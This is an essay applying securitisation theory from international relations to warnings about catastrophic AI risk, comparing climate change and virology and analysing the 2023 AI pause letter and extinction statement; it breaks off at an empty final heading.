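# How catastrophic AI risk becomes a security issue: expert threat reports and public campaigns

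## What it means to turn a risk into a security issue

Securitisation is a concept from the study of international relations. To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat to survival and to have other people accept that, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. A president who describes migration as an invasion, wins over parliament and then closes the border by decree has securitised migration. (Bankers use the same word for packaging loans into tradable securities. The two meanings are unrelated.)

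The concept is relevant to artificial intelligence because some researchers, company executives and campaigners now warn of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Experts write reports that assess the threat, and political campaigners try to make the public aware of it and to get somebody, usually a government, to take responsibility. Securitisation theory predates this debate. Its founders wrote about armies, economies, national identities and the environment, so applying it to AI extends their work to a case they did not discuss.

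### The Copenhagen School's theory

The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* traces it to the last years of the Cold War, when security specialists disagreed over whether their field should stick to military force or also cover poverty, migration and the environment. Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* criticizes those who wanted to widen the field for still assuming that security exists as a fact before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. If every human need counts as a security matter, he argued, the word covers the whole political agenda and loses its content. He wanted to know what makes something a security problem.

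Wæver's answer came from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin had pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them, such as saying "I do" at a wedding or leaving a watch to a brother in a will. Philosophers call such an utterance a speech act. Wæver treated "security" as a speech act too. When a state representative calls a development a security matter, they move it into a special category and claim a right to use whatever means will block it.

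Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* turned the idea into a full framework in 1998. A securitising actor declares that something, called the referent object, faces a threat to its existence. The referent object is often a state, but it can be an industry, a religious community, the climate or a single species. The actor addresses an audience, which may be the public or a much smaller circle of politicians, generals or business leaders. The actor asks this audience for extraordinary measures, meaning actions it would not accept as ordinary policy. Until the audience agrees, the actor has made only a securitising move, and such moves often fail.

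de Wilde, in *Environmental Security Deconstructed*, quotes the scale on which the three authors placed public issues. At one end are non-politicised issues, which the state leaves alone and nobody debates. Politicised issues belong to public policy, so governments make decisions about them and spend money on them. At the far end are securitised issues, where the claim of a threat to survival justifies stepping outside normal procedure. Issues can travel in both directions, and their place on the scale need not match the harm they do. The example in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online introduction to the theory, is road deaths. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, and societies mostly put up with them. Governments answered terrorism after September 2001 with large-scale surveillance, suspended civil rights and war.

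Securitisation theory does not settle whether a given danger is real. In *Security and the Environment*, Floyd quotes the 1998 authors as declining to "peek behind" an act of securitisation to check. Someone can therefore use the theory to study warnings about AI whether they believe the warnings, doubt them or have no view.

Speakers with authority achieve more. Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, note that authority can come from prestige or status as well as from office, which is why scientists can be securitising actors in their own right. De Wilde separates governments from private actors such as campaign groups, firms and individual scientists. Governments control taxes and can declare an emergency. Private actors can do neither, so they first seek public attention. For them, he suggests, the language of survival can be a way of getting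 an issue onto the ordinary agenda. On this reading, a campaigner who talks of extinction may be content with a law. De Wilde's example is Greenpeace, which described the Japanese and Norwegian whaling industries as a threat to the existence of a species and so made whaling a subject of public debate.

De Wilde adds that the speaker must have something to propose. A danger that nobody can do anything about is very hard to securitise, and an alarming report loses political force if its readers conclude that action would come too late. Every securitising move therefore starts arguments about both how large the risk is and whether the proposed answer would work. He also points out that protecting one thing usually harms somebody else, as when fishermen give up a catch or a factory closes. Those people have livelihoods to defend, but fighting back openly may help the campaign, because conflict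 attracts the media and raises the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to people compared with other issues. They can sometimes do better by ignoring the claim or talking up a rival threat.

### Humanity as the thing in danger

Most securitising moves concern a state or a nation. In 1995 Wæver thought this was almost part of the concept, since "security" had no tradition or literature apart from the state. But in 2009 he and Buzan introduced the term macrosecuritisation for securitisation on a scale above the state. Here the referent object may be a civilisation or all of humanity, and many smaller threats are treated as parts of one overarching threat. The Cold War was a leading example, because governments on each side fitted local conflicts into a single global struggle.

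A claim that AI could end the human species is a move on this scale. It is hard to find an equally broad audience for it, since no parliament represents all of humanity, and the political scientist Nathan Sears has argued that states usually fail to securitise threats to humanity as a whole. De Wilde, writing about the environment, saw another obstacle in the fact that global dangers seldom affect everyone equally. The First World War killed more Australians than Swiss, although Switzerland is only a few hundred kilometres from the main front. People who expect to suffer less have less reason to join a common response. Extinction would affect everyone, but many of the lesser harms that people fear from AI would fall unevenly.

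### Naming a threat and naming a risk

De Wilde starts his analysis with risk, the stage before securitisation. The usual formula multiplies the chance of an event by the damage it would do, but it is less objective than it looks because someone has to decide whose damage counts. People also tolerate some substantial risks, such as crossing busy streets, and seek out others, such as climbing the Matterhorn. In his usage, a risk becomes a threat when people come to see it as unacceptable.

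Critics objected that real warnings often lead to something between normal politics and emergency, for which the original theory had little room. Olaf Corry in 2012, and Thomas Diez and colleagues in 2016, responded by distinguishing two ways of presenting a danger. Kelle and Dando call these "threatification" and "riskification", or more plainly, threat-based and risk-based framing. Diez and colleagues count both as securitisation and regard the Copenhagen School's original concept as only the threat-based form.

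| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A direct and immediate danger to something's survival | Conditions that could lead to harm, more diffuse and further off |
| Demand | Emergency defence | Precaution and continuing oversight |
| Typical effect | Political leaders step in, and binding restrictions become easier to justify | Measures fall short of emergency, and specialists may keep much of the control |

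Kelle and Dando tested the distinction on American policy towards gain-of-function virology, in which researchers alter viruses to do more than they did before. The worrying cases make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US National Academies convened seventeen experts, most of them from biotechnology and the life sciences, to consider how terrorists might misuse such work. They were asked to reduce the danger while protecting progress in biotechnology, and Kelle and Dando judge that progress came first. Alarm rose again in the early 2010s, when two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets. In both episodes people talked mainly about risk, and scientists largely governed themselves.

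After COVID-19 emerged, people disputed whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The president and Congress joined the dispute, the risk was increasingly described as an immediate threat, and the United States adopted stricter oversight with legal force. The case is useful because the framing changed while the technology and the country stayed broadly the same. But we can't tell from it whether the framing caused the stricter oversight, because the pandemic had also killed millions of people, and politicians might well have acted however experts described the risk.

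### A scientific agenda and a political agenda

Much of the argument about environmental security depended on science that few politicians or voters could judge for themselves, a problem the Copenhagen School had not faced with military security. The 1998 book therefore distinguishes a scientific agenda from a political one, according to *Securitisation and the Environment*, a University of Tübingen review of the research that cites page 72. De Wilde explained the distinction more fully in his later chapter.

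The scientific agenda is experts' authoritative assessment of whether and how something is a threat. It consists of risk assessments and scenarios, and it produces a list of problems that already hamper present civilisations or might do so in future. On the political agenda, de Wilde writes, the question is whether the urgency people attribute to a threat makes it a political matter, and no longer whether the threat is "real or imaginary".

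He divides the political agenda into three parts: awareness of the issues that scientists have raised, acceptance of responsibility for dealing with them, and management. Management covers cooperation between states, the sharing of costs, enforcement, and the temptation to free-ride, which means benefiting from other countries' efforts while making none. Success in one part doesn't guarantee success in the next. Voters can know about a danger while each ministry believes another is responsible for it, and a government can accept responsibility and still fail to get its neighbours to pay.

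The two agendas therefore call for different kinds of proof. A scientist has to show that the evidence supports a claim and how uncertain the claim is, while a campaigner has to show that the matter is urgent and that a particular body should deal with it. Good evidence helps the campaigner but isn't enough. For example, the finding that something might happen within thirty years can be sound and still give people little reason to act this month.

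The agendas also differ in pace. De Wilde contrasts the lessons of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, with those of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Carson's readers learned from a reasoned assessment of risk, whereas people learned from Chernobyl because it was a disaster that filled the news. Studies build up slowly and describe causes that may lie decades back, while a disaster can change the political mood in days. People who warn of slow dangers therefore struggle to show urgency beforehand, and by the time events prove them right it is too late.

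The order of events also varies. De Wilde observes that in military affairs, politicians usually grow anxious first and academics then investigate whether the anxiety is justified. With the environment, alarming reports often came before the hazard. He was not writing about AI, which may not follow the environmental order.

The line between the scientific and political agendas is a simplification, as the people who draw it tend to admit. De Wilde remarks that the community which sets the scientific agenda is also a political actor. In *From ‘Securitization’ of Climate Change to ‘Climatization’ of the Security Field*, Oels sorted her material under science and politics for clarity, but called the line artificial because the two help to produce each other. Kelle and Dando report Trine Villumsen Berling's finding that scientific claims enter securitisation in several ways. Membership of the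 scientific community can lend a speaker authority, and any party can use facts to support its position. Science can also have the opposite effect, so an expert report may calm a debate by making an issue look so settled and technical that nobody can plausibly turn it into a security matter.

### What scholars dispute

The emphasis on speech drew early criticism. Baele and Thomson describe a large body of later work on practices such as building border fences, linking police databases across countries and creating specialist agencies. Scholars of the Paris School, a rival approach, put such routines at the centre. On their view, an issue can become a security matter without any leader declaring an emergency, so a researcher who reads only speeches would miss the change. For example, officials start treating travellers as suspects, equipment and procedures accumulate, and the sight of a border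 fence leads the public to see migrants as dangerous.

De Wilde in effect replies that fire brigades, police forces and armies all hold special powers, but outside emergencies, arguments about their budgets and working hours are ordinary politics. On this view, most routine security work sits in the middle of the scale, among politicised issues, and the theory can explain it without a second mechanism. This is convincing for a fire brigade, whose powers a legislature has openly debated. It is less convincing for a surveillance database that grew year by year without anyone voting on it, and the Paris School's argument seems stronger there.

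The Copenhagen School makes the success of a securitising move depend on its audience accepting it, but acceptance is hard to observe. People may agree with a pollster that a danger is grave and still oppose every emergency measure proposed. The public may be terrified while the one committee with legal power to act is unmoved. Baele and Thomson credit Thierry Balzacq with correcting the original account in 2005 by giving the audience a more active part and insisting that context and power relations affect the outcome.

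Floyd would drop acceptance as the criterion. For her, a securitisation exists when the relevant agent changes its behaviour and justifies the change by pointing to the declared threat. Researchers can check both the conduct and the stated reasons. She then compares the practice with the rhetoric to see who gained. If they match, she infers that the actor meant to protect the referent object; if not, the actor may have been protecting its own budget or its reason for existing. She places environmental security under President Clinton in the second category, because officials spoke of protecting the American people but, in her account, the administration itself benefited.

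Her test is easier to apply than the original, but a government can pass it by citing the threat as cover for a policy it wanted for other reasons. The test also misses cases where the public fully accepts the danger but can't get its government to act. The second problem matters more for a study of campaigns, so it makes sense to record acceptance and action separately and to say which of them the evidence concerns.

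Scholars also disagree about what counts as "extraordinary". According to the University of Tübingen review, Maria Julia Trombetta counts a securitising move as successful if it produces policies that would not otherwise have come about, and she thinks the Copenhagen School based its idea of the extraordinary too narrowly on military affairs. The reviewers add that a measure might be extraordinary because of its content, the procedure used to agree on it, or the fact that nobody had previously thought it legitimate or even possible. In 1998 the Copenhagen School concluded that nobody had securitised the environment at the global level, which looks wrong on Trombetta's definition.

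The last dispute is over whether securitisation is good. Wæver generally prefers desecuritisation, which means returning an issue to normal bargaining and debate. One reason is historical. The word "security" is associated with defence and the state, so using it gives the state a leading role, whether or not the state is good at handling the problem. The other reason is that those in power decide what counts as a threat and can always use the label to take control of an issue. Opponents who push for deep change therefore face rulers who can change the rules partway through. The 1998 book, as Floyd quotes it, calls desecuritisation "the optimal long-range option".

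The same authors made an exception for states facing an implacable aggressor, where they thought securitisation unavoidable. They also saw its tactical attraction for people trying to get attention for environmental problems. Floyd goes further and denies any general presumption against securitisation. She argues that suspending ordinary politics is always wrong only for someone who values democratic procedure above everything else, while someone who cares most about human well-being has to look at who benefits in each case. Ending the emergency treatment of an issue does not always lead to open debate, either. Floyd finds that under President George W. Bush, environmental issues lost their security label and then all but vanished from the administration's political agenda. Some critics, according to Critical Legal Thinking, object more bluntly that the climate crisis is dire enough to need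 the resources that securitisation can mobilise.

Floyd is right that the preference can't be absolute, as the 1998 authors themselves concede. But Wæver's point about power still holds. People who ask for emergency measures have to consider who will hold the emergency powers, because it will rarely be them.

### Five questions and an invented dam

Five questions cover most of what matters in a given case: who speaks, what they say is in danger, what measure they ask for, whose acceptance they need, and over what timescale. The example of an imaginary dam shows how to apply them.

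Suppose engineers at a provincial water authority find seepage at the foot of an old dam above a town. They estimate a one in fifty chance that the dam will fail in the next ten years, and expect a failure to kill 2,000 people. Multiplying the chance by the damage gives 40 expected deaths. They publish the figures, recommend keeping the reservoir a third empty, and ask for money for a two-year survey. The speakers are experts, the referent object is the town, the measure is a precaution within existing rules, and the audience is a budget committee. This is risk-based framing, and the issue is at most politicised.

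In March the mayor reads the report. Six weeks before the spring floods, she tells a rally that the town may not survive until summer. She wants the governor to drain the reservoir at once and skip the hearing that the law guarantees to the farmers who irrigate from it. The dam, the evidence and the referent object are the same as before. But the speaker is now a politician, the measure breaks a rule, the timescale has shrunk from ten years to six weeks, and the burden falls on the farmers.

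Only the governor can order the valves open, so the townspeople's support at the rally matters chiefly for the pressure it puts on him. If he says publicly that the town's survival is at stake and that the hearing must wait, his acceptance of the claim meets the Copenhagen School's condition. Floyd would look for him to lower the water and give the danger to the town as his reason. If he instead creates an office of dam security, staffs it with his allies and leaves the reservoir full, she would suspect that he was the one benefiting.

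Suppose he does nothing and the dam holds. By June the mayor looks like an alarmist, and the engineers will find it harder to get funding for their survey. But the dam's survival through the spring hardly tests their estimate, which gave it a 98% chance of lasting the whole decade.

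## Climate change: a scientific agenda and a political agenda

The Copenhagen School drew its distinction between the scientific agenda and the political agenda with environmental problems in mind, and climate change is a clear example. Scientists assess the evidence through a standing body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Politicians, diplomats and campaigners argue in parliaments, at summits and in the street, on a different schedule from the scientists.

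### A slow panel and uneven attention

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. One working group covers the physical science, another the effects and how people might adapt, and another the ways of cutting emissions. Unpaid researchers write the reports and send drafts to other experts and to governments for comment. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This procedure makes it hard for a government to disown the findings, but it is slow. The panel has completed six full assessments since 1990, at intervals that have grown from about five years to about eight.

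By 2007, politicians were already debating whether climate change causes wars. In the IPCC's assessment that year, Oels reports, the working group on effects discussed human security (the safety of people and communities, as opposed to states) only in its chapter on Africa. The panel had little to draw on, because peer-reviewed research on the question had barely begun. The next assessment, in 2014, gave human security a full chapter, but the studies published after 2007 contradicted each other. One team found a correlation between rising temperatures and African civil wars, and then another researcher tested eleven statistical models and found no significant link. Politicians took up this question before scientists had studied it much, the reverse of the order that de Wilde described for the environment.

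Political attention depends much more on events. In 1988 it rose after spring floods around the Rhine and during the hottest, driest American summer since the 1930s. Talk of climate as a security matter faded after governments agreed the UN climate convention in 1992, returned in 2003 and peaked in 2007. At the end of that year negotiators in Bali put off the main decisions until the 2009 Copenhagen summit. By then attention had shifted to the financial crisis, and President Obama had failed to get a climate law through Congress. The summit produced no binding agreement. The science had become no less worrying between 2007 and 2009, but Oels judges that the climate negotiations never regained the priority they had in 2007.

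### Toronto, 1988

*Second Only to Nuclear War* (Allan 2017) argues that climate change reached the international agenda even though scientific uncertainty about it had hardly fallen. The usual explanation credits an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who agree on the facts and bring them to governments. In that account, scientists improved their models, reduced the uncertainty and so persuaded governments that their interests were at stake.

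In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences group under Jules Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The US Environmental Protection Agency used the same range in 1983, and so did the scientists who met at Villach in Austria in 1985 and at Toronto in 1988. Over those nine years researchers grew more confident in the estimate but did not narrow it. They also found that other gases, including methane, accounted for about half of the existing warming, so the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide might arrive as early as 2030. This alarmed the scientists, who realised that they or their children might live to see it. But the media gave this finding little coverage, and it played no part in the political discussions.

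Better numbers would not have settled the argument in Washington, because the two sides accepted much the same science and disagreed about how far to trust human ingenuity. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing for a National Academy committee in 1983, thought that most rich countries would cope because people had always adjusted to changes in weather and climate. In the same year, Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes of the Environmental Protection Agency argued that people adapt well only to changes they see coming, and that unexpected ones could be catastrophic. They dismissed a cost-benefit comparison of prevention and adaptation as "little more than guesswork".

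According to Allan, the language used to describe climate change shifted in 1988. Earlier in the decade, scientists had warned that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block out the sun, destroy farming across the Northern Hemisphere and perhaps end the human species. The scientists and officials who met in Toronto in June 1988 borrowed from this debate. They described humanity as conducting an experiment on the atmosphere, with consequences that could be "second only to a global nuclear war", and recommended a 20% cut in emissions by 2005. They had no new evidence, but they stressed how much nobody could predict and gave that as a reason to act early.

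Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, echoed the Toronto text that September when she spoke of an "experiment", and the European Commission quoted it at length. In December the UN General Assembly used similar terms when it endorsed the creation of the IPCC. The Reagan administration wanted a panel led by government representatives. Its Department of Energy had rejected the Villach report on the ground that government officials had not prepared it, and the administration preferred such a panel to the early treaty talks that other American agencies wanted. The panel that people now treat as the authority on climate science was therefore also a way for governments to keep some control over it.

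Allan shows convincingly that the estimates stayed as wide as before and that phrases from Toronto reached official documents. It is harder to judge how much effect the phrases had, because the drought and the recent convention on the ozone layer, which offered governments a model, may also have had an influence. James Hansen, a NASA climate modeller, told reporters that summer that it was "time to stop waffling" because the evidence was strong that the greenhouse effect had arrived. Allan treats this as a change of tense, from warming that would come to warming that had come, but Hansen was also claiming greater certainty, which fits the older explanation rather well. Allan accepts that the two explanations are compatible. The scientists probably needed both a stable set of findings and a comparison frightening enough to interest a minister.

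### Generals, diplomats and declarations

Environmental groups had warned of millions of "climate refugees" since 1988, while the American and Australian governments were reluctant to accept there was a problem. From 2003 defence and foreign ministries took up the theme. The Pentagon commissioned a worst-case scenario in which a sudden 5°F fall in temperatures in North America and Europe led to shortages, mass migration and war. Somebody leaked it to the press in 2004, but it had no obvious effect on American policy. President George W. Bush had already withdrawn support from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, and in 2005 his administration deleted the phrase "environmental security" from the National Security Strategy.

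Eleven retired American generals and admirals made another attempt to present climate change as a security issue in 2007, in a report for CNA, a consultancy with its origins in the US Navy. *The Environmental Security Debate and Its Significance for Climate Change* (Floyd, 2008) describes their concern for military bases near the sea and their suggestion that climate change could contribute to terrorism. The officers wanted emissions cuts as well as armed forces better prepared for disasters abroad. Defence ministries have since done more to prepare than to cut emissions. Many now plan for relief missions, flooded bases and equipment that has to work in greater heat, although it would be hard to attribute this planning to one report.

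The most prominent move came on 17 April 2007, when Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on climate change. The venue was controversial because the Council has only fifteen members and can impose sanctions and authorise force. Most speakers from developing countries said the subject belonged in the General Assembly or the climate negotiations, where every state has a seat. Yet speakers accepted much of the argument that climate change was a security threat, with 80% agreeing that it was likely to harm the security of people in developing countries and 27 of the 55 governments represented linking it to violent conflict.

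The response was mild. Small island states took the matter to the General Assembly, and in 2009 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told it that climate change was a "threat multiplier" that makes poverty, weak institutions and old quarrels more dangerous. He recommended development, disaster preparation, legal protection for displaced people and conflict prevention. In 2008, the EU's foreign policy chief, Javier Solana, and commissioner Benita Ferrero-Waldner had asked for early warning of migration and conflict and for a binding 2°C limit on warming. When member states reviewed the EU's security strategy that December, France pressed for changes to reflect the danger, but the states could not agree on any.

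A decade later the activist movement Extinction Rebellion made the declaration of an emergency itself a demand. By August 2022, eighteen national governments had declared a "climate emergency", according to a 2022 article by Albert that a student essay, E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse*, cites. A government can make such a declaration without using any emergency power. McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures*, lists what the real thing might look like:

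- an international ban on mining, trading or using fossil fuels
- large solar geoengineering projects, which would reflect sunlight away from the Earth
- sanctions or military intervention against countries responsible for heavy fossil fuel use or deforestation
- a new institution with the power to enforce climate commitments

By 2024, states had not even agreed on economic penalties for missing their own emissions targets. The final text of the 2023 summit in Dubai omitted a commitment to phase out fossil fuels, and global emissions were still rising.

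Repeated alarm also has a drawback. Allan cites a warning that images of climate catastrophe become hard to sustain if the catastrophe doesn't come quickly. He suggests that campaigners spend more effort describing a future in which people have dealt with the problem.

### Whether the moves succeeded

The scholars who disagree about the result mostly agree that climate change became a permanent topic in international politics and that governments did not treat it as they would treat a war. Buzan and colleagues had expected something like this, because they thought most environmental threats lay in an "unspecified, relatively remote future", too far away to cause panic.

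Oels applied the Copenhagen School's standard to the years after 2003 and found that the securitisation of climate change had failed. After the attacks of September 2001 and during the financial crisis, heads of government held crisis talks and pushed through laws with little consultation. On climate, they used existing forums. Nearly all the demands were directed at the ordinary UN negotiations, and most of the people who called climate change a security threat wanted nothing beyond those negotiations. Floyd explains in *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security*, an essay for E-International Relations, that Wæver saw this as a problem for his own theory, because people were using the language of survival to get a treaty signed, which is part of normal politics.

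Trombetta counts new policies as success, so she draws the opposite conclusion from much the same record. Her main example is the European Union's common energy policy, under which member states agreed to raise the share of renewable energy to 20% and to use energy more efficiently. In *Environmental security and climate change*, she calls appeals to climate security "fairly successful", though she notes that environmental threats are often overlooked in favor of more urgent ones. But it is hard to know what governments would have done without these appeals. Trombetta says that concern about the climate had merged with concern about energy supplies, and a government worried only about imported gas might also have built wind farms.

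In 2008 Floyd called the securitisation of climate change "a double-edged sword". It made the public and politicians pay attention, but governments that treat climate change as a matter of energy security may choose remedies that hurt other people. Her example was biofuels. Farmers may clear healthy forest to grow the crops, which can cancel out the saving in emissions, and demand from rich countries can threaten food supplies in poor ones.

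In her E-International Relations essay, she set three conditions for a morally justified securitisation. There must be an objective threat to survival, whatever the securitisation is meant to protect must contribute to human well-being, and the response must be sincere and appropriate to the threat. Writing in the early 2010s, she thought that climate change did not yet meet the first condition in the West, though it might for low-lying islands such as Tuvalu. She added that the world might soon cross the threshold, but she did not say where it was. This omission is a problem for slow dangers such as climate change, because emissions cause damage years later, and a government that waits until it is sure the threshold has passed may have lost its best chance to act.

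Results differ across de Wilde's three parts of the political agenda. Awareness is high. Governments still dispute responsibility, and part of the dispute is over what the threat is. The University of Tübingen review quotes the UN Development Programme's 2007–08 report, which blamed "profligate consumption in rich nations", whereas the British had spoken of border disputes and migration. Management is the weakest part, as the lack of penalties shows.

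### The comparison with terrorism

Terrorism is also an uncertain danger, and governments responded to it with many of the extraordinary measures they withheld from climate change. McDonald compares how the United States, Britain and Australia handled the two after September 2001. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 mentioned climate change in passing. The main British and Australian defence documents of 2003 left it out, while the Australian one had a full chapter on terrorism. The three governments went to war in Afghanistan and Iraq, widened surveillance and police powers, and restricted civil liberties in ways that fell hardest on Muslim minorities. Nearly 90% of Americans supported military action in Afghanistan in October 2001.

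Part of the reason is that a terrorist attack is sudden and has a culprit, whereas scientists could not say definitively that climate change had caused a particular flood. States also have armies, police and spies to use against terrorists, but no country can stop global warming alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's explanation was that Americans believed fighting terrorism would bring large benefits soon at an acceptable cost, but did not believe this about cutting emissions.

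McDonald accepts that all of this mattered but thinks the beliefs of political leaders mattered most. Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain. Nobody in the administration applied that rule to climate change. President Bush suggested that serious action on emissions would raise fuel prices and threaten the American way of life, while his government paid for two long wars.

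This explains why those leaders made no securitising move on climate, but it is less able to explain what happened under their successors. In 2022 the Biden administration called climate change potentially existential for all nations, and by 2023 the British and Australian governments were describing it as a matter of national security. McDonald still finds no exceptional response in any of the three countries. If leaders with such different beliefs all stopped short of emergency measures, the limits on what one state can do and voters' reluctance to pay probably matter more than he acknowledges. In a 2019 poll, Australians ranked climate change as a more serious threat than international terrorism, but McDonald notes that their concern tends to fall when a government commits to acting.

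### How far AI resembles climate change

None of these scholars was writing about AI, but AI clearly resembles climate change in some ways. People can use an AI system built in another country, so no government could fully protect its citizens by regulating its own companies. Voters and ministers can't check the central claims themselves and have to rely on experts. Responsibility is also open to dispute, since companies can blame their competitors or governments that have passed no rules, and governments can blame one another. Responsibility may be easier to assign for AI, though, because a few companies build the most capable systems, while almost everyone burns fossil fuel.

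The evidence on AI risk is very different from the evidence on climate change in 1988. Scientists had known about the greenhouse effect since the nineteenth century and had measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously for thirty years. They knew that it was rising and how it affected temperature, and their estimate of the resulting warming had held steady for almost a decade. AI systems' test scores have risen too, but researchers have no accepted way to turn a test score into a probability of catastrophe, and the systems that worry people most have existed for only a few years.

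The delegates at Toronto could stress that nobody knew how bad the warming would be because few experts doubted that there would be warming. Anyone who makes the same argument about AI has to expect some experts to answer that there may be no catastrophic risk at all. Experts who assess AI on the IPCC's model therefore start with less agreement. They also have to work faster, because an assessment that took seven years would describe systems that developers had long since replaced.

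## The 2023 open letters on pausing AI and on extinction

In early 2023 AI had no expert body like the IPCC. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The best-known warnings about AI that spring came in two open letters. The first asked companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. The second was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

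### The call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in 2023. The institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also called for ordinary policy measures, including a new regulator, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

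In the letter, the institute asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, or "risk loss of control of our civilization." These dangers differ enormously in size and in how soon they could arrive, so people with different worries could sign the same text. The institute also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and answered that this point had come.

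*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused campaign groups. Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The other signatories saw the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. Somebody shared it on social media before the embargo ended, and people added false names to the list. The institute still soon counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total has since reached 31,810. Mila, which Bengio founded, publicised his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

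OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment on the first day, according to Fortune (2023). Within the week, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, a policy group, had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO had urged governments to adopt its ethics framework for AI. When people asked what anyone could achieve in six months, the institute conceded that the rules it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer", but it hoped the letter would help to "channel the political will". De Wilde saw the same tactic in Greenpeace's campaign against whaling.

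The institute's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, which took place after biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA. The comparison is loose because the biologists had stopped their own work, whereas few people at the leading AI companies signed the letter, so most signatories were asking others to stop.

### The sentence on extinction

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times journalist Kevin Roose reported on it the same day in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). More than 350 people had signed, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei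 of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed, including its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared a Turing Award with two of the signatories, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

The center first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. The text then circulated inside the companies. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a list of thirty proposed interventions would have diluted the message, and that a short statement let people sign even if they disagreed about the exact risks or remedies. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their fears only in private.

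The center gives a similar reason in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*: experts can find it difficult to raise the most severe risks. A public list creates "common knowledge" because each researcher learns that colleagues are worried and that they know this about each other. In Austin's terms, publishing the list was a speech act. It changed what a respectable scientist could say in public without adding any new finding about AI.

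| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | A campaigning think tank, with professors, executives and members of the public | A research and advocacy group, with AI scientists and company heads |
| What is in danger | Honest information, jobs and human control of civilisation | The human species |
| Measure requested | A halt of at least six months, by government order if necessary | Global priority, with no particular measure |
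| Whose acceptance is needed | A handful of AI companies, then governments | Not specified |
| Timescale | Immediate | None |

The pause letter clearly calls for an extraordinary measure. Governments could hardly present a compulsory halt to a lawful industry's main research as routine policy, and anyone could check by the end of September whether the halt had happened. The extinction statement warns of a larger danger but asks for much less. It sets no deadline, and a government can claim to have made the danger a priority by giving it a budget or holding a conference.

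The wording of the extinction statement recalls the Toronto statement of 1988, although the Toronto delegates also recommended an emissions target. Politicians took up the extinction statement far more readily than the pause letter, probably because they could attach their own policies to it. By de Wilde's standard, it should have been the weaker of the two because it made no proposal.

### What the signatures could prove

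The extinction statement was persuasive mainly because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the signatories as "Top AI Scientists" and listed their credentials: people who wrote the standard textbooks, three Turing Award winners, and the two most cited computer scientists in the world. The Center had confirmed each name by email or personal contact, which avoided the earlier letter's trouble with impostors. The statement's own page labels each signatory as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Amodei are labeled as scientists, and Altman as a notable figure. Hassabis and Amodei have done serious research, but they also run companies that sell AI, which the label leaves out, although their job titles appear next to it.

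A long list of eminent signatories is good evidence that people who know the technology well take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Someone who invented a method for training neural networks has no special knowledge of how a state would respond to a rogue system or how hard it is to kill everyone. The statement also included no estimate, mechanism or method for readers to check.

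The pause letter's references included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote that paper, has become a prominent critic of existential-risk talk, so a citation in the letter did not mean that the cited researcher agreed with it.

Both letters therefore used the authority of the scientific agenda to influence the political one. Scientists have as much right as anyone to sign a petition, so this was not dishonest, but it becomes a problem when other people later quote a petition as though it were an assessment.

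### From Strasbourg to Bletchley Park

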